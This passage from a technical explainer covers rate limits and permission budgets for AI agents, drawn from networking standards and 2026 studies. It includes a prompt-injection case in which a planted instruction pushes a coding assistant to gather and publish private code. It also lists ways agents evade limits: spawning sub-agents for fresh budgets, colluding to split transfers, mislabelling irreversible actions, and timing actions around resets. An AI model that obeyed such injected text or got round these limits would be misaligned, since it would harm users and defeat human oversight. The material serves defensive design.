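The pair with the lowest rate gives the smallest daily maximum. Raising the rate by 10 a day reduces the capacity needed by only 2.5 tokens, because the extra refill has just six hours to accumulate before the afternoon batch. But a rate of exactly 50 a day leaves no margin. If the agent regularly sent even one more email a day, the excess would build up until the limiter began to refuse ordinary work.

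A refill of 60 tokens a day and a capacity of 40 is a reasonable choice. It uses the whole allowance of 100 and leaves five spare tokens for an unusual afternoon. A refill of 80 and a capacity of 20 would have the same daily maximum, but would refuse ten of the 30 emails every morning.

Heckmann and colleagues assume that the sender knows its needs before it starts. This is true for a film stored on a disc but not for an agent, whose needs may change completely from one week to the next. A record of past emails still gives a better starting point than dividing the daily limit by a round number.

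The bucket's capacity *b* and refill rate *r* also determine how far a reviewer can fall behind. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* shows that if a router sends data on at a rate of at least *r*, the data waiting in it never exceeds *b*, and nothing waits longer than *b*/*r*. The same limits apply to a person who reads the agent's sent mail around the clock at 60 messages a day. With *b* = 40 emails and *r* = 60 emails a day, at most 40 emails are ever unread, and none stays unread for more than 16 hours. An employee who clears the backlog at 17:00 and goes home until 09:00 could return to 80 unread emails, the most the agent can send in 16 hours.

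All these figures count tokens, and they limit the number of emails only if every email takes at least one token. Suppose instead that an email takes one token per 100 words. A five-word email then takes a twentieth of a token, and a bucket that admits 100 tokens a day admits 2,000 such emails. Internet traffic specifications prevent this by setting a minimum size. Shenker and Wroclawski (1997), in *General Characterization Parameters for Integrated Service Network Elements*, define a "minimum policed unit" and count any smaller packet as that size, so that one can calculate the most packets a sender could produce. With a minimum of one token per email, the agent could again send at most 100 emails a day.

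### What happens over long periods

In the first column of the comparison table, the largest total is 200 times the smallest, but in the last column it is only 1% larger. Each envelope is roughly a fixed extra amount, which depends on the algorithm, plus *L*/*W* for every unit of time. The extra amount matters a lot over a minute or a day, but over a year it is tiny compared with the 36,500 emails allowed at the nominal rate. The sliding counter and the exponential limiter allow slightly less than that rate, only because the agent can't send a fraction of an email, and the gap shrinks as the limit grows.

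None of these algorithms limits the total number of actions an agent can take over its lifetime. The token bucket's *b* + *r*τ grows without end unless *r* is zero, and so does every other envelope in the table. An agent working through the whole customer list can send 99 evenly spaced emails a day indefinitely, and no limiter in the table will refuse any of them. A smaller refill rate slows the agent but doesn't stop it. With *b* = 40 and *r* = 60 per day, it can still send 21,940 emails in a year.

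### A bucket for permissions

The same bound can apply to an agent's permissions as well as to how often it acts. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes using a token bucket to limit how long an agent can hold extra permissions. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions, which use no tokens, and can request more within limits set by its owner. A trusted component outside the agent issues the credentials and removes tokens from the bucket for as long as the agent holds any extra permissions. When the bucket is empty, this component withdraws every extra permission at once.

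The rate at which a permission uses units depends first on what it lets the agent change. In the suggested scale, reading uses 1 unit a minute, writing uses 3, and changing settings or access rights uses 9. This rate is then multiplied by two factors, each at least one. One grows as the session approaches a forbidden combination of untrusted input, private data and a way to send information out. The other grows when the agent makes many requests in a short time, and decays with a half-life.

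Let the agent's exposure be the extra permissions it holds, each weighted by its basic charge and multiplied by the minutes it is held. Over any interval,

exposure ≤ starting budget + refill during the interval + approved top-ups.

As with emails, exposure is bounded because each unit of it uses at least one unit of budget, and the budget never goes below zero. This case adds top-ups. When the agent requests something that exceeds its remaining budget, its owner may approve extra credit, which the agent can spend only on the approved permissions. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their bound restates one from budget-aware role-based access control, an earlier scheme for human users, and that it would hold for any metered budget.

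Their example is a coding assistant whose budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. By their formula, the assistant can accumulate at most 7,800 units of exposure in a day without top-ups. Only 600 of those come from the starting budget, which two hours of refill would replace, so the refill rate matters far more than the capacity over a day. Over a year, the bound exceeds 2.6 million units. A single read permission uses 1.5 units a minute, less than a third of the refill, so this limit too allows a small amount of extra authority indefinitely.

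In the first of the two main cases, the assistant has to repair a failing software build. It spends units on read access for six minutes while it finds the fault, adds write access for six more, then gives both up. The task uses 93 units. Requesting both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have used 240.

In the other case, the assistant reads a malicious instruction, hidden in a public discussion, to collect its user's private code and publish it. The assistant requests read access to one private repository (a store of code) per minute. The repeated requests and the private data raise the total charge from 3.5 units a minute to 49.3, which leaves too little budget for a ninth repository. About 18 minutes after the first request, the budget runs out and the assistant loses access to all eight.

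Adding up the times gives about 116 repository-minutes of exposure. The bound for those 18 minutes is 690, so the multipliers kept exposure to about a sixth of the bound. But the bound doesn't depend on the multipliers, and Parkinson and colleagues say the multipliers add no guarantee of their own. An attacker who spaced out the requests would face lower charges and could get more exposure from the same budget.

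These numbers come from a short simulation with settings chosen to make the mechanism visible, and Parkinson and colleagues warn against reading them as an empirical result. Nobody has yet shown that an agent would respond to the prices by choosing less powerful tools. The bound holds either way, because the issuing component enforces the budget, provided that every route by which the agent can act passes through that component. Even then, withdrawing permissions takes time, and the agent can exceed the bound by whatever it holds in the meantime. For eight read permissions and a one-minute delay, that would be eight more units.

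They also caution that the bound limits exposure but not harm, because a disclosure can happen in seconds. In the simulated attack, eight private repositories were readable for at least 11 minutes each, long enough to copy all of them. A separate rule that forbids the dangerous combination outright prevented publication. For authority whose misuse can't be undone, they recommend either such a prohibition or approval for every use.

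If the company's bucket took tokens only for minutes of access to the mail server, the email agent could write to every customer in one minute. A bucket that takes a token for each email limits the number of messages directly, but the first email it allows could still be the harmful one.

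## How can limits be combined to hold down bursts, long campaigns and whole fleets?

Every algorithm described so far works best over one length of time. A bucket of five tokens that gains one a minute prevents a sudden flood, but it lets an agent send more than 1,400 emails in a day. A sliding log that allows 100 emails a day prevents the high daily total, but the agent can still send all 100 in a second and do the same every day for years. A company can require each email to pass several limiters at once.

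### The smallest envelope

An email is sent only if every limiter in the stack allows it. The number of emails sent in any interval of length τ therefore can't exceed the smallest of the limiters' envelopes at τ, whichever algorithms the company combines.

Suppose each email must pass three limiters: a token bucket that holds 5 tokens and gains one a minute, a sliding log that allows 100 emails in any 24 hours, and a cap of 500 emails that never refills.

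| Interval | Bucket | Sliding log | Cap | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 | 100 | 500 | 6 |
| 1 hour | 65 | 100 | 500 | 65 |
| 24 hours | 1,445 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| 7 days | 10,085 | 700 | 500 | 500 |
| 30 days | 43,205 | 3,000 | 500 | 500 |

The bucket's column uses the simple formula *b* + *r*τ. If the interval excludes its endpoint, as in the earlier comparison, the exact totals are 5 for a minute and 64 for an hour.

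An agent that sends as fast as the combined limits allow has sent 100 emails after 95 minutes. It then waits for the log entries to expire and sends the next 100 at the same pace a day later. At this rate, it reaches the cap about an hour and a half into the fifth day.

The smallest envelope is always a safe figure, but it can be too high. Over 25 hours, the smallest of the three envelopes is the log's, at 200 emails. The agent can actually send at most 165, with up to 100 in the first 24 hours and up to 65 in the last hour, because the bucket stops it from sending a second batch of 100 at once. The lower total helps a company whose employee needs an hour to notice a problem and stop the agent. It doesn't help if the employee needs two hours, because the bucket would allow 125 emails in that time and the log's 200 would again be the limit.

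Public services stack limits in the same way. According to *Rate limits for the REST API*, GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, generally allows a program to make no more than 80 content-creating requests a minute and no more than 500 an hour. A program running at the per-minute limit would reach the hourly limit in just over six minutes.

Amazon's email service combines limits much like those in the example. According to AWS's *Managing your Amazon SES sending limits*, each account has a quota for any rolling 24-hour period and a maximum rate per second, and it can exceed that rate only in short bursts. A new account starts with 200 messages a day and one a second. The quota counts recipients instead of messages. At one message a second, an agent could use the day's quota in under four minutes, leaving a person very little time to step in.

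The stack should also check every limiter first and record an email only if all of them admit it. If the cap counts an email before the stack has checked the log, its count will include emails that never go out. An agent that has sent its 100 for the day and retries once a minute would then use up the cap's other 400 in less than seven hours.

### A second bucket for the peak rate

Networks have long paired a large bucket with a small one. Arch Linux's *tbf*, a manual page for the token bucket built into Linux, explains that an administrator can set a peak rate to stop a full bucket from emptying at maximum speed. Linux enforces the peak rate with a second bucket too small to release a burst. In the manual's example, the sustained rate is half a megabit per second, the peak rate is one megabit per second, and the large bucket holds five kilobytes. After an idle period, the sender can run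 at the peak rate for about a twentieth of a second before slowing to the sustained rate.

Shenker and colleagues wrote the same arrangement into their internet standard as a single formula. In any period of length *T*, a sender may send at most

*M* + min(*pT*, *rT* + *b* − *M*),

where *p* is the peak rate and *M* is the size of the largest packet. The first option inside the brackets gives *M* + *pT*, the envelope of a small bucket that holds one packet. The second gives *b* + *rT*, the envelope of the large one. The formula is the rule of the smallest envelope applied to two buckets.

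A bucket with a capacity of 40 and a refill of 60 a day limits the email agent to 100 emails in any 24-hour period, but the agent can still send 40 at once. Adding another bucket that holds one token and gains one a minute spreads that burst over about 41 minutes without changing the daily maximum. If a monitor raises the alarm after ten minutes, the agent will have sent 11 emails instead of 40.

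Two buckets can also sort traffic into grades. Heinanen and Guerin (1999), in *A Two Rate Three Color Marker*, describe a device that gives each packet a colour. One of its buckets refills at the peak rate and the other at a lower "committed" rate:

- If the peak bucket has too few tokens for the packet, the packet is red, and neither bucket loses any.
- If only the committed bucket has too few, the packet is yellow, and the device takes tokens from the peak bucket alone.
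- Otherwise the packet is green, and the device takes tokens from both.

A network might discard red packets, carry yellow ones without guaranteeing delivery, and give green ones a low chance of being dropped. A yellow packet takes nothing from the committed bucket, so a sender that goes too fast for a while doesn't lose its guaranteed allowance. Green and yellow packets together must stay within the peak bucket's limit, and green packets must also stay within the committed bucket's limit. For the email agent, the peak bucket could set a hard limit on its actions, and the committed bucket could set the level at which someone starts to review them.

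### Caps for paced campaigns

Buckets and windows can't stop a paced campaign, a long series of actions that stays under every periodic limit but adds up to a large total. A cap on the total that never refills can stop one. If an agent writes to 99 customers a day, a cap of 500 stops it on the sixth day.

The cap is the easiest limiter to build, since it needs only a count that never goes down, but choosing its size is harder. If the agent's ordinary work takes 50 emails a day, it will reach a cap of 500 in ten days. Someone then has to decide whether it may continue, which is the purpose of the cap. But if that person approves every extension without reading the outbox, the cap becomes a fixed window of about ten days, reset by hand.

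The key also needs to outlast the agent. Like the per-run totals in *Bounded Autonomy*, a cap tied to one agent's identity resets whenever someone replaces that agent with a fresh copy. A company worried about long campaigns would do better to attach the cap to the mailing project or the customer list.

### Why separate limits add up

When one email must pass several limiters, the smallest envelope applies. When several agents each have a limiter of their own, the envelopes add up, because an email has to pass only the limiter of the agent that sends it. If each of *N* agents has a bucket with capacity *b* and refill rate *r*, together they can send up to

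*N*(*b* + *r*τ)

emails in an interval of length τ. Ten agents that each have the stack above can send 60 emails in a minute, 650 in an hour, 1,000 in a day and 5,000 in all. Shenker and colleagues use the same rule to describe several streams of traffic at once, adding their refill rates together and adding their bucket sizes.

There may be more limiters than agents. AWS keeps a separate email quota for each geographical region, so an account that sends from five regions has five quotas. If an agent can start sub-agents and each one receives a full bucket, the agent chooses *N* itself and the total has no upper bound.

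Packet networks can rely on their senders not all bursting at once, but agents in a fleet are much less independent. They may run on the same model with similar instructions, and a single news item or malicious message can prompt them all to act at once.

Small limits don't divide well among agents. If a company split the five-token bucket evenly among ten agents, each agent's bucket would hold half a token, which is never enough for an email. A tenth of the daily log would allow ten emails, so a busy agent would have its eleventh refused even if the other nine agents were idle.

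### Shared and hierarchical limits

If the ten agents share one bucket, their combined maximum is *b* + *r*τ, regardless of the number of agents, but one agent can use the whole allowance. GitHub counts requests from all programs acting for the same user towards that user's hourly limit. The limit is usually 5,000, but certain approved apps can continue until the shared count reaches 15,000. If such an app makes 10,000 requests, the user's own access tokens have none left for that hour, while the app can make another 5,000.

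A hierarchy of limits restrains a whole fleet as well as each agent. Each email counts against the agent that sends it, the workflow (the group of agents working on one job) and the agents' owner, and it goes out only if it fits within all three limits. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, likewise counts each use of a resource against the acting process and every process above it in the chain.

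Suppose the company runs two workflows of five agents each. It sets sliding daily limits of 20 emails for each agent, 60 for each workflow and 100 for the company. The agent limits add up to 200 and the workflow limits to 120, both deliberately more than the company's 100, so that a busy agent can use allowance that a quiet one leaves unused. One faulty agent can send at most 20 emails a day, and the whole fleet at most 100. If all five agents in one workflow malfunction, they can send at most 60, which leaves 40 for the other workflow.

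### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

A parent agent can give a sub-agent part of its own budget to keep, instead of having the sub-agent's actions charged to every level above it. *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's, so the two can't spend the same amount twice. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent with a budget of 100 could give a child −50 and end up with 150. The next version fixed this.

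*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that a whole fleet stays within its original budget if each agent's own use plus the budgets it gives its children fit within its own budget. If a lead agent with 100 emails gives 30 to each of two sub-agents, it may send at most 40 itself. The same rule applies to each sub-agent that delegates further, so adding up use from the lowest level shows that the total never exceeds the original 100. Retries come out of the same budget, and the allocation can be checked before any agent starts work.

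Dividing an allowance among sub-agents also has a weakness, because one may finish with some left over while another has run out. It also requires careful bookkeeping. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that a parent can spend the same allowance twice if it gets a refund for an action that seemed to time out but later completes.

In a third approach, from *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a sub-agent inherits the record of what its parent has used. The budget has six ceilings, including one on irreversible effects, and each can only fall from one agent to the next. With a limit of 100 emails, for example, a sub-agent whose parent has used 70 starts at 70 and may send at most 30. Muruaga proves that no agent in such a chain can do more damage than the one above it, but the proof covers only a single line of delegation. If the parent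 starts three sub-agents and each begins at 70, they could send 90 emails between them unless their emails are also counted on one shared record.

### A simulated fleet of purchasing agents

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) contains the most detailed test of a shared limit. It simulates 50 agents that buy supplies for one company. Each agent may spend up to $50,000 on a purchase and has its own rate limit. The company is willing to lose at most $250,000 in a trading day, which the simulation divides into 1,000 steps. For 50 of those steps, an alert about rising prices makes each agent 100 times as likely to propose a purchase.

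The limit applies to the loss that would remain if the company tried to undo a purchase. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of the price on average, so a $20,000 order leaves an average loss of $5,000. The company can't know the exact loss in advance, so it charges 52% of the price to the shared budget, an amount that the loss exceeds only one time in 20. Before a purchase goes through, the software that runs the agents checks the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the company. If the charge fits within all three, the software adds it to each. Otherwise it refuses the purchase.

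With only the per-agent limits, every purchase was within the rules, but the fleet still exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs. The average loss was 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000. With the shared budget, no run exceeded the tolerance, and losses averaged about 48% of it.

Both results follow closely from the settings, as the researchers themselves say. A full budget holds charges of 52 cents for every dollar spent, while the losses average 25 cents, and 25/52 is 0.48. When the researchers increased the fleet and left the tolerance at $250,000, the per-agent limits were safe with ten agents, but losses reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 and 48 times with 1,000. A fleet of 1,000 is 20 times as large as one of 50, and 20 × 2.4 is 48. The overdraw therefore grows in proportion to the number of agents, just as *N*(*b* + *r*τ) does. A company with 1,000 purchasing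 agents would probably accept a larger loss than one with 50, so the figure of 48 is less informative than the proportional growth.

The shared budget also capped the total when colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass the individual limits. Those limits alone let the whole amount through, while the shared budget let through $459,000. Also limiting each agent or other spender to 5% of the budget cut this to $200,000.

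A circuit breaker, which halts the fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance, did worse because it can react only to purchases that have already gone through. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when they were reported to the breaker instantly and 2.2 times when they were reported 50 steps late.

### What the shared budget costs

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also measured how much useful work got through, since a limit can be perfectly safe by refusing everything. The budget admitted all the routine purchases before the alert and 14% of those in the burst. It was then used up, so ordinary purchases had to wait for the next period. Doubling the budget left more room for purchases, but up to 33% of runs then exceeded the tolerance.

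In one test, a faulty workflow used up most of the shared budget, and a second workflow that was working correctly completed only 48% of its purchases. One of several fixes tried, a sub-budget of 60% of the total nested inside the shared one, raised this to 89%, and the company's overall limit still held.

In another test, a human or other authority could approve up to 50 extra purchases in each period. This restored activity after the burst to 93% and added $75,000 of exposure, equal to 30% of the tolerance. The approved purchases go on a separate account, and the study counts a run as overdrawn only if the unapproved losses exceed the tolerance, so the extra exposure can't make a run fail. Its safety depends on how carefully the authority reviews the requests.

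The test of a paced campaign was less encouraging. An attacker spread purchases over three periods, and 72% of the campaign got through because the budget reset in each one. A second budget covering all three periods, set at 1.5 times the tolerance, was "an outage or a no-op". The study gives little explanation, but its settings suggest how an outage could happen. Routine purchases use about 85% of the budget in each period, so three periods of ordinary work need about 2.5 budgets, and a total of 1.5 runs out before the second period ends. A cap can separate a campaign from ordinary work only if the ordinary work fits beneath it. An email agent that needs 50 messages a day has the same difficulty with a cap of 500.

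### When counting is not enough

All the email limits so far give every message, or every recipient, the same weight. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler argue that a count is a poor measure when some actions leave larger losses than others. A cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract each count as one action. A limit that treats them alike will be unsafe if it is set for mild actions, and too strict to be useful if it is set for the worst case.

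Their budget charges different rates for different types of purchase. With a mix of refundable and final purchases, it let through 1.8 times as much value as a cap on the total price, and 1.7 times as much as the best single-rate alternative. The advantage shrank to 1.2 times as the types became more alike.

An email limiter could similarly take more tokens for a message that has an attachment or goes outside the company. The agent shouldn't set these amounts itself. In the proposed design, a trusted registry determines an action's type from the tool the agent calls. If it can't identify the action, it takes the largest number of tokens that might apply.

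The scheme depends on accurate charges. When the charges were halved, 32% of runs exceeded the tolerance. Charging 26% of the price when losses average 25% leaves almost no margin, so using the full budget brings losses close to the limit, and chance determines whether they exceed it. Halving the charges has the same effect as doubling the budget, which is why the two failure rates are nearly equal. Charges that are too low are also hard to notice, because the recorded balance stays within the limit throughout. Charges that are too high are obvious because the agents can't get their work done. When charges were four times too high, only 5% of the proposed value went through.

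Two other failures are more serious. When colluding agents got final transfers recorded as refundable, losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. Losses also exceeded it in 59% of runs when the alert that caused the burst made purchases harder to undo, cutting the average recovery from 75% to 25%, even though every purchase was charged to the budget as designed. Raising the charge per purchase during the burst helped only if the system recognised the burst almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and after ten steps the correction no longer helped.

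This second failure has a close parallel in email. A false message to one customer is easy to correct. If 50 agents send the same false message on the same morning, customers compare the messages and come to distrust the corrections too, so the harm is more than 50 times that of one message.

### What the simulation leaves unknown

In the simulation, the per-agent limits fail even when every part works as designed. The simulation can't show how often a real fleet would face such a burst, because Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose the burst's size and timing themselves. They also derived the correct charges from the same distribution that generated the losses. A real company would have to estimate those charges from past losses, and for many actions it has very few. The researchers therefore describe their safety results as optimistic, but they consider their estimate of lost work pessimistic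 because the simulation never returns budget to an agent that cancels a purchase.

One study tested whether agents act together, using 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, one of customer-service tasks and one of attacks with planted instructions. Agents given the same task tended to take the same outside actions. On average, a single planted instruction led to the same action in 84% of the runs that encountered it, even though those runs had different tasks.

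That is good evidence that a shared trigger can make a whole fleet act, and so that the agents' separate limits are likely to add up in practice. It doesn't show how many agents in a working company would see the same trigger on the same day, because a benchmark presents it to all of them by design.

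## What should happen to an action that exceeds the limit?

When the email agent has sent its 100 emails and tries to send another, the company can have the limiter refuse the email, delay it, or refer it to a person. The algorithm determines when an email exceeds the limit, but the company has to choose what happens to it.

Network engineers call the first response policing and the second shaping. A policer discards or marks excess traffic as it arrives. A shaper queues the traffic until it fits the limit, which takes memory and adds delay. Discarding packets usually does little harm on the internet, because the sending computer resends any packet that isn't acknowledged and slows down. An agent has no built-in response like this. After a refusal it may wait, give up, try a different tool or repeat the request at once, depending on the model, its instructions and the software around it.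 Networks have no equivalent of referral, because nobody could inspect packets one at a time.

### Emails that go out late

An agent's action may no longer be useful after a long delay, whereas a packet that arrives half a second late usually still serves its purpose. In the earlier leaky-bucket example, the agent submitted 100 emails at 09:00 on Monday and the last one left the queue at 08:45 on Tuesday. By then the customer may have withdrawn the complaint, or a colleague may have settled it by phone. The agent may also have closed the case as if the email had been sent. The queue should therefore return "queued" and an expected sending time to the agent, never "sent".

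An action can safely wait if the longest possible delay would not change its meaning. Most newsletters and archive copies can wait, but a reply in a live conversation or an order at a quoted price cannot. Corrections are the worst actions to delay. If the agent submits 60 wrong emails and then a correction, the queue sends the correction last, 14.4 hours after the first wrong email. A small separate allowance for corrections would avoid this.

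Delay does make mistakes easier to catch. At noon on Monday, 87 of the 100 emails are still in the queue, where an employee can delete them. But stopping the agent must also stop the queue, or those 87 emails will keep going out until Tuesday morning.

Before it releases an email, the queue should check that:

- the agent still has permission to send it, and nobody has suspended the agent;
- the facts behind the email still hold, for example that the customer hasn't written again;
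- nobody has sent the same message by another route;
- the email hasn't passed an expiry time set when it joined the queue.

OpenPort has an optional mechanism for the second check that Zhu and colleagues designed for actions that wait for human approval. When an agent proposes an action, the server computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the data that the action depends on. It computes the hash again just before carrying out the action. If the two hashes differ, the server refuses the action, and the agent has to request a new check and a new approval. For an email, the data could include the latest message in the conversation and the customer's account status. The check can't detect changes outside that data, such as a phone call that nobody recorded.

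### What a refused agent receives

Web services normally answer an excessive request with HTTP status 429, "Too Many Requests". They can add a Retry-After field with the number of seconds to wait. The right number depends on the algorithm. Suppose the agent sends 100 emails at 09:00 on Monday and tries again at 09:10:

| Limiter | Next email allowed | Retry-After |
|---|---|---|
| Token bucket | Monday 09:14:24 | 264 seconds |
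| Fixed window, reset at midnight | Tuesday 00:00 | 53,400 seconds |
| Sliding counter | Tuesday 00:14:24 | 54,264 seconds |
| Sliding log | Tuesday 09:00 | 85,800 seconds |
| Non-refilling cap, now used up | Never, unless someone raises it | No suitable value |

For the cap, the limiter should return a different error, so that the agent stops trying.

An accurate Retry-After also gives the agent the time of the reset. Under a fixed window, the agent needs only that time to send one full quota of emails just before a reset and another just after. Revealing the time doesn't weaken a sliding log, because its limit holds however the agent schedules its emails.

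Servers usually send Retry-After only once the agent has hit the limit. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has been working on header fields that a server can also attach to successful responses. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martínez Ruiz and Miller, 2026) defines two. RateLimit-Policy gives the limit and the window, such as 100 requests in 86,400 seconds. RateLimit gives the amount left and the number of seconds it must last.

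The draft doesn't prescribe an algorithm, so a limit of "100 in 86,400 seconds" could describe almost any limiter in this comparison. The number of requests remaining is only a hint, because the server may lower it or refuse a request even when some remain. If a response also carries Retry-After, the client must follow Retry-After instead.

An accompanying error format lists the policies that the client has exceeded. This would help an agent subject to several limits decide whether to wait briefly, if it has used up a one-minute allowance, or to involve a person, if it has used up a cap. The format also has separate errors for a temporary shortage of capacity and for a suspicious pattern of requests.

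These fields are not yet a standard. Pardue reviewed revision 10 in *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review* and found that the technical design "seems sound", but marked the document "Not Ready", mainly because of many small problems. Revision 11, dated 23 May 2026, was still a working draft, set to expire on 24 November 2026.

OpenPort goes further and pairs each reason for refusal with a recommended response:

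| Reason | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| It has reached a rate limit | Wait, follow Retry-After, and check for updates less often |
| A policy forbids the action | Inform the operator and not retry blindly |
| The action needs approval | Accept that it is now a draft awaiting review |
| The underlying data has changed | Repeat the check and obtain a new approval |
| The same request has already succeeded | Treat it as done |

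A language model could confuse a rate limit with a ban if every refusal looked alike. It will keep trying a banned action if it thinks the action is only rate-limited. If it mistakes a rate limit for a ban, it may abandon useful work or look for a way around the limit.

### Retry storms

If many agents retry as soon as a server refuses them, the retries add to the load that caused the refusals, creating a retry storm. A shared reset time can start one even if the agents wait before retrying. Polli and colleagues give the example of a daily limit that resets at 18:00, when all the waiting clients are likely to return at once. They suggest that the server add a random amount to the wait time it announces.

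When the server gives no waiting time, OpenPort requires clients to back off cautiously, for example by waiting longer after each failure and adding a random delay. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HIVEMIND*, give a typical formula. The wait before retry *k*, counting from zero, is

min(maximum, base × 2^*k* + random amount between 0 and base).

With a base of one second, the first wait is between one and two seconds, the second between two and three, and the third between four and five. The doubling reduces the load quickly, but the random part stays small. Ten agents refused at the same moment all make their first retry within one second of each other, and each later wait adds at most one more second of spread. Under this scheme, a Retry-After value replaces the whole calculation, including the random part, so the agents retry together unless the server gives them different times.

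Retries can also duplicate an action. If the mail server sends an email but its confirmation gets lost, the agent may send the email again. OpenPort handles this with an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same for every attempt at one action. If the server has already completed an action with that key, it returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action.

### Concurrent agents under one limit

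HiveMind is a program that sits between a group of agents and their model provider. It limits how many requests are in progress at once, keeps track of the provider's rate limit, and slows down when errors or delays increase. It also retries failed requests, so the only effect on the agent is a longer wait.

Agyemang and colleagues built it after an incident on 15 April 2026, when they ran 11 coding agents at once on a single API key. Three failed after using about 45,000 tokens each. The researchers say that all 11 would have succeeded if they had started five seconds apart. However, two of the agents lost their connections and the third received a gateway error, so it isn't clear that a rate limit caused the failures.

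The main experiments used a simulated provider and scripted agents, which made a series of calls and stopped for good at the first error they could not recover from. With five agents sharing 50 requests a minute, none failed. With 10, 20 or 50 agents under the same limit, every agent failed without HiveMind, compared with 10%, 10% and none with it. The researchers also recreated the incident, with 11 agents sharing 60 requests a minute and 13% of requests failing at random, and switched off parts of the system in turn:

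| Configuration | Agents that failed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0 |
| No cap on simultaneous requests | 0 |
| No rate-limit tracking | 0 |
| No slowing down after errors | 1 |
| No retries | 7 |
| Only the cap on simultaneous requests | 9 |

Retries clearly mattered most. Smaller differences are probably due to chance, because in the main results the full system lost two of the 11 agents in the same scenario.

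Agyemang and colleagues argue that retries need central coordination because agents that retry independently would collide. Their experiment didn't test this, since no configuration had each agent retrying on its own with random delays. They also ran ten agents against each of two real model servers on local machines. Those servers queue requests internally, and no agent failed with or without HiveMind, so these runs show only that HiveMind adds less than three milliseconds per request.

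All these limits applied to calls to a model, where a late answer is usually as good as an immediate one. The same hidden retries would be risky for emails, because they would send a refused email later without notifying the agent of the delay.

### Referring an action to a person

By default, OpenPort refers any action that changes data to a person. The agent's request becomes a draft, which records the proposed action, its risk level and the policies in force at the time. The person approves or rejects the draft through a separate interface, and the agent can't approve a high-risk action with its own credentials alone. The agent can check the draft's status while it waits.

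Zhu and colleagues require the server to refuse requests that exceed a rate limit, rather than refer them, and to do so before it creates a draft. This keeps a runaway agent from filling the review queue without limit, but their reference limit of 240 requests a minute would still let one agent create up to 345,600 drafts a day.

Approvals therefore need their own limit, based on how much a person can read. Suppose an employee can carefully review 20 emails a day and the agent submits 300. Either 280 of them wait and go out of date, or the employee starts approving emails unread, while the records still show a human decision for each one. The company could instead allow 20 drafts to wait at a time and refuse any more. The review queue is then a leaky-bucket queue that drains at the reviewer's speed. Each agent also needs a smaller limit, so that one agent can't fill the queue.

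Batching reduces the work if the emails are alike. If the agent wants to send the same notice to 40 customers, the employee can read it once and look through the list of recipients. Ordinary software can compare each email with the approved text and set aside any that differ. The approval should cover exactly those messages, because a general permission to send 40 more emails would let the agent decide later what to write. The permission scheme of Parkinson and colleagues restricts top-ups in the same way.

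Approving a batch takes one decision but sends 40 emails. An employee who approves 20 batches a day adds 800 emails to the agent's ordinary 100. The company therefore needs to limit decisions and also cap approved emails, as Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation caps approved purchases.

The limiter should count these emails when they are sent, not when the agent proposes them. Otherwise, an employee who approves three days of drafts on Thursday morning could release them all within a minute, even though the agent proposed them slowly.

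### Showing the agent its remaining allowance

An agent that knows how much of its limit is left could save its last emails for important messages and have fewer actions refused. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by giving agents their total and remaining budget at every turn. The agents used two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model and worked mainly in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent completes requests by writing code. The budgets there covered turns, tokens or calls to the apps.

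Information alone was not enough to keep the models within budget. The larger model completed 37% of its tasks within a budget of 36 turns, and the smaller one completed 19%. Across the range of token budgets, the larger model stayed within budget in fewer than half of its runs.

The researchers then trained the models with rewards that penalised overspending. The better versions completed more tasks within budget and overspent less often, including with budgets not used in training. A fixed penalty for any overspending generally led to the best compliance, but apparently meant that fewer tasks were completed. No version complied every time, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget "still requires a cutoff".

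The trained agents also combined more calls when they had fewer turns. With a budget of ten turns, they made up to 1.9 app calls per turn, compared with about 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. A model trained only to complete tasks made about one call per turn at any budget. The prompts advised every agent to combine calls, so this was the intended behaviour, but it could be a problem when a limit is meant to restrain an agent. An agent that sees it has five emails left might put more recipients on each one, which is another reason to count recipients.

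The study doesn't isolate the effect of showing the allowance, because every agent saw it. Lamb and colleagues report that earlier work by Liu and others, on agents that search for information, came closer to isolating this effect. Giving those agents a larger budget for tool calls did not improve results by itself, but showing large models their total and remaining budget could help when combined with strategies for planning and checking.

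Showing an agent its remaining allowance may also encourage the agent to use it. Budget managers have long worried that departments spend whatever remains at the end of the year to avoid losing it. A fixed daily window creates the same incentive every night, and so does a full token bucket, which can't gain tokens until the agent spends one. Polli and colleagues warn that rate-limit fields can trigger a burst. In their example, a client has 10,000 units left and ten seconds to go in a window of 1,000 seconds. If it divides one number by the other, it will send 1,000 units a second, a hundred times the policy's intended average. An email agent that learns at 23:59 that it has 100 emails left and 60 seconds to use them could make the same mistake.

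The experiments by Lamb and colleagues can't show whether agents rush to use an expiring allowance, because each budget lasted for a single task and never refilled. Their trained agents generally used more turns and tokens when the stated budget was larger, but they also completed more tasks. The number of app calls changed little with the budget and depended mostly on how hard the task was. This is the closest result to a test of an action limit, and it suggests that stating a smaller number in the prompt may do little to reduce an agent's actions. But the calls included harmless look-ups as well as changes, so the result is weak evidence about emails. A company could test its own agent by running it on the same tasks with the allowance shown and hidden, then comparing how many emails it sends in the last hour before a reset.

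## When does a deployed limiter admit more than its formula allows?

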